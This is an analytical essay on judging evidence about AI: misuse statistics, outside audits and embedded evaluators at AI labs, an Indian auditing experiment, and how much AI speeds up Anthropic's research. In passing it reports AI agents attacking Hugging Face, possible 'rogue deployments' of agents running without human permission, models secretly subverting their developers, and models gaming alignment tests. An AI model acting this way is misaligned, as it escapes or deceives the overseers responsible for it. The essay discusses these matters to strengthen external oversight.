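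Governments have better evidence about what models can do than about what attackers do with them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This improvement makes a rise in misuse more plausible, but it can't show that one occurred, because models could improve just as quickly even if attackers ignored them or companies blocked their misuse.

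The largest academic study of criminals' own discussions found less change. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground forums for AI-related discussions, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. AI had helped with spam, bots and some romance scams, but they saw little sign of widespread disruption elsewhere. Coding tools mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts.

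They later extended the data to July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, mostly for routine software work, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. This adoption is a reason to be careful with counts from Anthropic alone. The number of criminals it catches could rise just because more people, including criminals, now use Claude.

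### What to do when the figures disagree

Anthropic's September report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little to lower the skill barrier for beginners. Before deciding that either side is wrong, a reader should go through these steps:

1. Write out both definitions in full, including the unit and the boundary.
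2. Compare the dates and the models people were using.
3. Compare the populations, and note who could appear in one source but not in the other.
4. Find out how each side selected its cases.
5. Correct for any difference whose size is known, and see whether a gap remains.

The definitions differ, since Anthropic's sentence is about what a relatively unskilled attacker can now do, while the forum study is about what most beginners manage to do. The dates overlap, as Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and the forum data continue into July. The populations differ a lot because Hughes and colleagues left out state hackers and serious organised crime, which feature heavily in Anthropic's report.

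Selection probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic picked striking successes, while a criminal who has found a profitable method may not describe it on a forum. Hughes and colleagues saw the effect of selection in their own work when they used a language model to pick threads about AI-assisted coding. On its own, that sample gave a "wholly misleading" picture compared with random samples. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

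Anthropic and the forum study could therefore both be right if a few unskilled people now carry out serious attacks with AI while most who try fail. The study can't refute Anthropic's individual cases, but it is evidence that Anthropic's sentence doesn't describe ordinary cybercriminals.

The fifth step can make a gap larger. The 4-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware used about 1 Wh per prompt, four times Google's figure for Gemini. Correcting for the different boundaries widens that gap, because the 1 Wh covers only the graphics chip and would rise if it included the rest of the computer. The boundaries therefore don't explain the gap, though a reader who skipped the correction might have thought they did. A better explanation is that the small model reasoned at length, for about 29 seconds per prompt, on a machine that wasn't serving many users at once.

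People could also use these steps to excuse any company claim, since no two studies match perfectly. The likelihood ratio gives a stricter test. A study contradicts a claim if its result has a ratio below 1. If the ratio is 1, the result isn't evidence for or against the claim, however good the study is. The UK institute's capability tests have a ratio close to 1 for the claim that Anthropic's share of riskier accounts really rose, because the models would have scored the same whether or not it did. Mandiant's investigations would contradict a claim that AI directly caused most breaches in 2025, but Anthropic didn't make that claim.

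To test Anthropic's trend properly, a researcher would use the same detectors to find misuse in each half of the year, draw a random sample from each half, and score every account using the same amount of evidence. If the share of riskier accounts then stayed flat, the published rise would be wrong. Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders would need its permission to run this test.

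## What outside reviewers learn when a company lets them in

Outsiders need a company's permission to check most of its internal practices, as they do to check Anthropic's misuse figures. Several AI companies gave that permission in 2026, but with conditions that affect what readers can conclude from the results.

### Degrees of access

A third-party assessment is a review by an outside body, with or without access to non-public information. This table runs roughly from the least access to the most. Its example is a company's claim that it monitors internal use of its models.

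| What reviewers get | What they can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company has published a monitoring policy, and whether its statements agree | Whether staff follow the policy |
| The released model | How the product behaves | Anything about internal use |
| An unreleased model | What the model could do if nobody stopped it | Who uses it, and who is watching |
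| Documents and answers that the company selects | Whether the company's account is detailed and consistent | Whatever the company left out |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people know the policy, and where they see gaps | How common the gaps are |
| Internal records that reviewers can search | What share of sessions the monitor read, and what happened to the ones it flagged | Sessions that nobody logged |
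| A place inside the company | Whether the monitor catches staged attacks, and problems that reviewers come across while working there | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |

Reviewers need records they can search themselves to confirm that staff always follow a policy. Someone has to attack the monitor to find out whether it works, as David Rein of METR did at Anthropic.

Who selects the evidence can matter more than how much of it there is. Suppose reviewers draw 300 sessions at random from a complete list and find that the monitor read all of them. If it had read only 99% of all sessions, they would get this result only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the true share is probably higher. If the company picks the 300 sessions, the same result shows almost nothing, because a company that monitored only half its sessions could easily find 300 that the monitor had read.

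Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and a model that does this could do serious damage inside the company long before its release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety.

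Level 1 was the highest level anyone in AI had reached by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier models. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Auditors would then see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine risk more broadly across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about something important.

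An audit at today's levels protects better against honest mistakes than against lies. An auditor who asked for a list of every platform where a filter runs might have caught Anthropic's missing contractor filters, because nobody was trying to hide them. A company that wanted to hide an unreleased model could probably still omit it from what it tells the auditor.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Until auditors do this, readers should check when a review was done before applying it to a newer model.

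Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which carry out such reviews and would benefit if companies commissioned more. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's claims about how urgently the world needs audits, but it hardly affects the levels, which show fairly plainly that current audits are weak.

### How METR reviewed four companies

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote that the review involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

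The process had several steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
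4. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so this was a real gain in independence. METR made minor edits in the final week to correct errors or add information that companies offered.

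That final check was useful but probably lopsided. If a company spots an error that makes it look bad, it will point it out, but it has less reason to mention one that makes it look good. A reader can therefore be a bit more confident in the unflattering facts that remained after the week, but the check adds less support for the flattering ones.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without any public notice. The order of the steps suggests that it could have read METR's private report before leaving. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies besides the four named ones joined and then withdrew.

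Suppose six companies had joined, three of them with serious problems, and two of those three had left after reading METR's findings. The public report would cover four companies, only one of which had serious problems. A reader who took those four as typical would estimate that 25% of companies had serious problems, when the figure among those that joined was 50%. The findings about the four would still be sound, but the four wouldn't be a fair sample of the industry.

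**Redactions.** Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly noted this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. METR also stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, which is reassuring by that standard.

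But this statement is about METR's question, and a reader may have a different one. A reader who wants to know what share of Google's internal sessions a person reviews can't use the statement to rule out that someone removed the answer. METR also says that companies removed some details that supported its main claims, so METR may have had better evidence for its conclusions than it could print. Readers have to take that extra evidence on trust.

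Anonymising a finding puts every participant under suspicion. If a report revealed only that one of four companies lacked some safeguard, a reader with no other information should assign each company a 25% chance of being the one without it. The three that had the safeguard would have a reason to say so publicly, as in the economists' theory of silence, but a promise not to discuss the review might stop them.

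METR depends on good relationships with the companies it reviews, and it acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as setting "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

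A reader should therefore trust METR's criticisms about as much as before but be less reassured when METR publishes none. Suppose a reviewer unconcerned about its relationship with a company would publish a criticism 90% of the time when the company has a given problem and 2% of the time when it doesn't. A reader who starts at 50% and finds no criticism should put the chance of a problem at about 9%. If concern for the relationship lowers the 90% to 60%, that chance rises to 29%. A published criticism would put the chance at 98% in the first case and 97% in the second.

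By the same reasoning, the lack of a ranking doesn't suggest that the four companies were equally safe, since METR was avoiding ranking them. Readers also can't expect to fill the gaps from what METR's staff say in public. METR (2026) has published parts of its confidentiality policy, which asks staff to avoid saying, outside official communication, things like no lab has anything close to a certain ability. Staff could also leak what they know by betting on a public prediction market.

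Despite these pressures, METR published a report that was unflattering to the four companies. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them very robust. This conclusion is about the industry in general, so no single company had much reason to fight it. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure of the pressures makes it easier to believe that it wasn't hiding worse ones.

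### Who decides what reviewers can publish

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After details came out, company leaders promised much deeper access for embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations and work inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

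Evaluators quickly replied with conditions of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names METR and Brundage's institute, AVERI, as members of the coalition behind it. The letter asks companies to:

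- choose evaluators that have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on what they find
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the board directly
- protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering
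- give them the access of a senior employee who does similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff

The letter allows redactions only if they are temporary and protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Many of the signatories work for organisations that could be hired as evaluators, so they have an interest in generous terms, but a sceptical reader would want these terms too.

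Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations than in their public promises. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that they wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

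The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The two anonymous sources may have had their own interests in the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it had kept a right of approval over some reports.

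Trade secrets were the companies' main worry. An evaluator who has watched one company train its models could take its methods to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The concern is reasonable, but some trade secrets are also relevant to risk. The amount of computing power a company uses for training, for example, would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to judge how dangerous the next model might be. One person with experience of past reviews told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

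Having employees watch the evaluators would protect secrets but make the evidence somewhat less reliable. A company researcher who thinks a safeguard is badly designed may not tell the evaluators while a colleague is taking notes.

### The terms by December

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

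The published terms differ a lot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes at length Apollo's description of its own terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
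|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redactions | Only in preset categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

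In these three agreements, the companies have largely given up the power to block a conclusion, but they still have a lot of power over the evidence. If OpenAI redacts the evidence, Apollo can still publish its conclusion, but readers have to trust Apollo's judgment. Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to explain publicly how restrictions affected their work, so readers can at least find out that something is missing.

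Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI confirms this, the report contains an admission by the company, which is strong evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then have reason to suspect that the answer was embarrassing, though OpenAI might also have refused because the engineer was wrong.

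Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public report could therefore be entirely favourable even if Transluce had found a serious problem in one of them, so the report would be almost no evidence for or against claims about them. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

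Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

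Slack messages matter because, like the memo about LibGen in the case against Meta, they weren't written for outsiders. An engineer who knows that an evaluator will quote her may choose her words carefully, but she has already written last month's messages.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible organisations, but he concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's promise, which seems fair. The dispute continued into early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to settle the questions it set out to answer, and a report of "no evidence found" would mean little.

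The results will take time. Transluce was due to start its six weeks in early December and hopes for broader access in 2027, but METR has already published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

Companies still choose their reviewers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The report came out on the same day in September that Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but if a company can pick one reviewer and turn down another, readers should want to know who else asked for access.

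### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

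According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent agencies recheck a random selection of readings.
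- In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, 59% of plants were over the limit, but standard audits reported only 7%. If all of that 7% really were over the limit, then out of every 100 plants, 93 passed and 52 of those should have failed. A clean audit therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

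Across all pollutants, 29% of the standard audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, which would lower that rate to about 6%. The dirtiest plants also cut their pollution, and the state later adopted key parts of the system.

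Plants got all the changes together, so this comparison can't show how much random assignment achieved without the rechecks or the central fund. But both groups used the same kind of audit firms, which suggests the old system's main problem was incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Applying this to AI takes some care. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody has an equally reliable way to recheck whether a model would sabotage its developer. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign at random, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model. Gujarat's regulator could also act on accurate readings by penalising plants. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that almost 10% of plants had their water or electricity cut off for some time as a penalty in the year before the experiment. By contrast, an AI company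 that gets a bad review today mostly faces bad publicity.

The experiment still helps explain METR's admission about working relationships. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce. Removing the fee relieves only part of the pressure, because an unpaid evaluator can still lose the access it needs to do this kind of work. Random assignment would address that more directly, even if regulators had only five or six qualified organisations to choose from.

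From January 2028, a new Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If "commission" means that each company picks and pays its own auditor, the law will repeat the arrangement Gujarat's plants used before the experiment. The results there suggest adding at least random rechecks.

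### Can anyone audit a vague claim?

Even an independent auditor needs claims specific enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so she isn't opposed to outside reviews.

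She also argues that scientists have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that no company has published a set of claims covering all the important questions. An auditor could therefore confirm every claim a company makes and still not know whether its models are safe.

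Cotra would rather have reviewers work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safeguards that work, which is hard now because sharing details privately is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the reviewers, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

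*Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before Cotra's post, contains an answer to part of it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also judge the company against its own stated policies, the law and the industry's best practices, using measures the auditors choose instead of the company's. A company then can't escape scrutiny by being vague. If it says only that it "takes security seriously", an auditor can still check who is able to copy the model's weights and compare that with good practice elsewhere.

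This answer works well where a decent standard exists. Companies have protected secrets from thieves for decades, and auditors know roughly what good protection looks like. It works much less well for the risks Cotra is writing about. If no company knows how to tell whether a model is secretly working against it, even the industry's best practice may be bad, and an auditor who finds that a company follows that practice learns little about the danger.

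Reviewers can also help companies write better claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes reviews that aim to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has four such claims. One is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this, but confirming it would take records of all internal use, far more than "one part of one model's training". Another is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which can't be shown false until the claim includes a number and names a monitor.

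Cotra's objection therefore applies most strongly to broad verdicts such as "the risk is low", and much less to claims about what a company does. An auditor with the right records could already check whether a monitor read 90% of sessions, or whether a person reviewed every change to the training code. Those answers would give the scientists Cotra wants to involve some reliable facts to start from, though they wouldn't settle whether the models are safe.

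The harder disagreement is over who gets to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would allow the public version of a report to be summarised or redacted, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators. Cotra wants outsiders to be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. She concedes that complete openness is impossible, and the METR report she worked on described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. A reader who gets only a conclusion has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. That is usually better, but how much better depends on the reviewer's record, and most of these organisations have published very few such reviews.

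## A worked case: how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is one of the few reviews with this kind of access. The question is a good test of the whole procedure because Anthropic has published many figures about it, and outsiders have measured similar work elsewhere.

"AI is speeding up research at Anthropic" could mean that staff finish tasks sooner, that they produce more valuable research, or that the company's models improve faster. These claims need separating because staff could finish tasks four times as fast while the models improved no faster than before, for example if everyone still had to wait for the same experiments to run.

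### Anthropic's own figures

Most of Anthropic's figures come from its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The last figure in the table comes from informal staff polls described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Figure | Date | What Anthropic counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4x | March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as estimated by the median of 130 research staff | Staff are guessing |
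| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of lines merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Lines aren't time or value |
| 8x | April–June 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Quantity, not quality |
| 76% | May 2026 | Share of the most open-ended coding sessions that succeeded | Claude judged the success |
| About 52x | April 2026 | How much faster Mythos Preview made code that trains a small model | Depends on how slow the code was to begin with |
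| 64% | April 2026 | How often Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than a researcher had taken | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course |
| About 12x | October 2026 | Average speed-up in staff's own work with the best internal model | Staff voted with emoji on Slack |

Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures were unaudited and came days after Anthropic had filed to go public. The company had a lot to gain from being believed. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making AI that improves itself ("closing the loop") the core of the business plan. Anthropic also volunteered caveats, which deserve more belief than the headline numbers because they went against its interest. It said that the 8x was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain and that it expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below 4x.

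The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up work. Suppose Claude writes 80% of an engineer's code and checking it takes her no time, so coding takes a fifth as long as before. If coding used to fill 30% of her week, the same work now takes 76% of a week, which makes her about 1.3 times as fast overall. But checking does take time, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. AI may also help with the other 70% of her job, but the 80% figure doesn't measure that.

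The essay gives two baselines for the 8x figure. In one place it compares output in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, and in another it compares today's output with 2021–2025. Anthropic also reports that output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two comparisons can't both give exactly 8x. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The difference doesn't matter much here, but it suggests that the 8x is approximate.

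The 64% result depends heavily on which cases were chosen. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So the 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. Claude's judgment does seem to be improving, though, since the best model of November 2025 scored 51% on the original test.

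The fourfold uplift comes from one of several staff surveys. METR lists surveys of fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, one of 132 people in 2025, and the 130-person poll about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic ran on Slack. LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread about an earlier system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. A few very large answers can pull the mean well above the median in this way, so it matters that Charnock and colleagues call the 4x a mean, while Anthropic's essay attributes it to the median respondent.

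In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions.

### What "4x" could mean

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic's system card didn't make clear what it meant by productivity uplift. It separates several meanings:

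- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast without AI, including thinking, writing and meetings.
- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees without AI.
- Current work acceleration: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- Fraction of work done by AI: for example, AI does three quarters of the work and people do the rest.

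Making each researcher four times as fast (a serial 4x) is much more valuable than having four times as many researchers (a parallel 4x), because four people can't always split a problem between them. Current work acceleration, the speedup on the tasks people now do, can be large even when AI adds little value, because people start doing whatever AI makes quick.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. With AI, she does the same experiments in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building dashboards that would have taken her 200 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 240 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report a 6x speed-up. But if the dashboards are only as useful as 10 hours of her old experiments, the value of her week's work has risen from 40 to 50 hours' worth of those experiments, or 1.25x.

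Anthropic's June essay partly addresses this problem by describing the poll as covering "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which should exclude the dashboards. METR still guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would inflate the answers. The wording also doesn't specify what counts as output.

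Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic was getting a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55x. It thought well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If it came to believe the 4x figure, it would tentatively shorten its median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since they also need computing power for experiments. Redwood Research uses a simple formula for this:

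research progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing)^0.45

If computing stays the same, the last term is 1, and a 4x labour speed-up gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Research is also only part of AI progress. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect:

overall progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

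The same formula gives these results for other labour speed-ups:

| Serial labour speed-up | Research progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x (the March poll) | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |
| 12x (the October polls) | 3.9x | 2.9x |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those values a 4x speed-up would make overall progress about 1.3x or 2.1x as fast. Under any of these exponents, a reader who took "4x more productive" to mean that AI was improving four times as fast would greatly overestimate the rate of progress.

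Anthropic used a very different conversion in the Mythos Preview system card, estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. Redwood Research's formula gives more than 5x progress for a 40x speed-up, although the formula may not hold for increases above about 30x. Anthropic may never have treated its 4x as a serial speed-up, but in that case it should have said so next to the number.

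### What outside studies found

METR has run two trials of whether AI speeds up programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, believing that it reduced the time tasks took by roughly 20%.

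This result can't refute Anthropic's 4x, because it covers 16 people on other projects, using tools about a year older than Mythos Preview. It is much better evidence about how accurate self-reports are. The developers were competent engineers, but they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x would really be about 2.7x, though nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people and better tools.

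METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took 4% less time among the 47 new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The central estimates correspond to speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

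METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because developers who were enthusiastic about AI stayed out of the study. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The missing developers and tasks probably make the measured speed-up too low.

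A rough calculation shows how much too low the estimate might be. Suppose developers held back a third of their work, measured by how long it would take by hand, and AI made that third ten times as fast. Suppose AI also cut the time for the rest by 18%, as it did for the returning developers. The total work would then take 58% as long as without AI, a speed-up of 1.7x. Even these generous assumptions give a speed-up well below 4x for developers in late 2025.

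Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4x and 2x.

The survey probably overstates AI's benefits, the opposite error from the trials. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains in value of 10x or more, and concluded that the two whose public work it could see were both overstating. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that it slowed developers down.

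| Study | Speed or value with AI | People and period | Likely error as a guide to Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.84x speed | 16 developers, early 2025 | Too low: older tools |
| Follow-up trial | 1.2x and 1.04x speed | 57 developers, from August 2025 | Too low: older tools, and many of the best uses of AI are missing |
| Survey, speed | 3x | 349 workers, early 2026 | Probably too high: self-reports |
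| Survey, value | 1.4x to 2x | The same workers | Probably too high, but closer to what matters |

But Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than most of the survey's respondents, so their speedup may have been larger. An estimate of 2x could be too high for the respondents and still about right for Anthropic.

METR recruited the participants and held the data in all these studies, so Anthropic couldn't have passed its own mistakes on to them. But the survey and Anthropic's poll share a source of error, because both rely on people imagining how they would have worked without AI. The survey's 3x therefore only weakly supports the poll's 4x. The trials measured time directly and suggest a much smaller effect, though they used earlier tools.

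This evidence makes it likely that AI was making Anthropic's staff meaningfully faster by spring 2026, but doubtful that the gain was equivalent to a fourfold serial speed-up. It can't establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, because that requires data on the models themselves.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and never asked to try the unreleased models itself, so any error in the scores Anthropic supplied would have carried over into METR's results.

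Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

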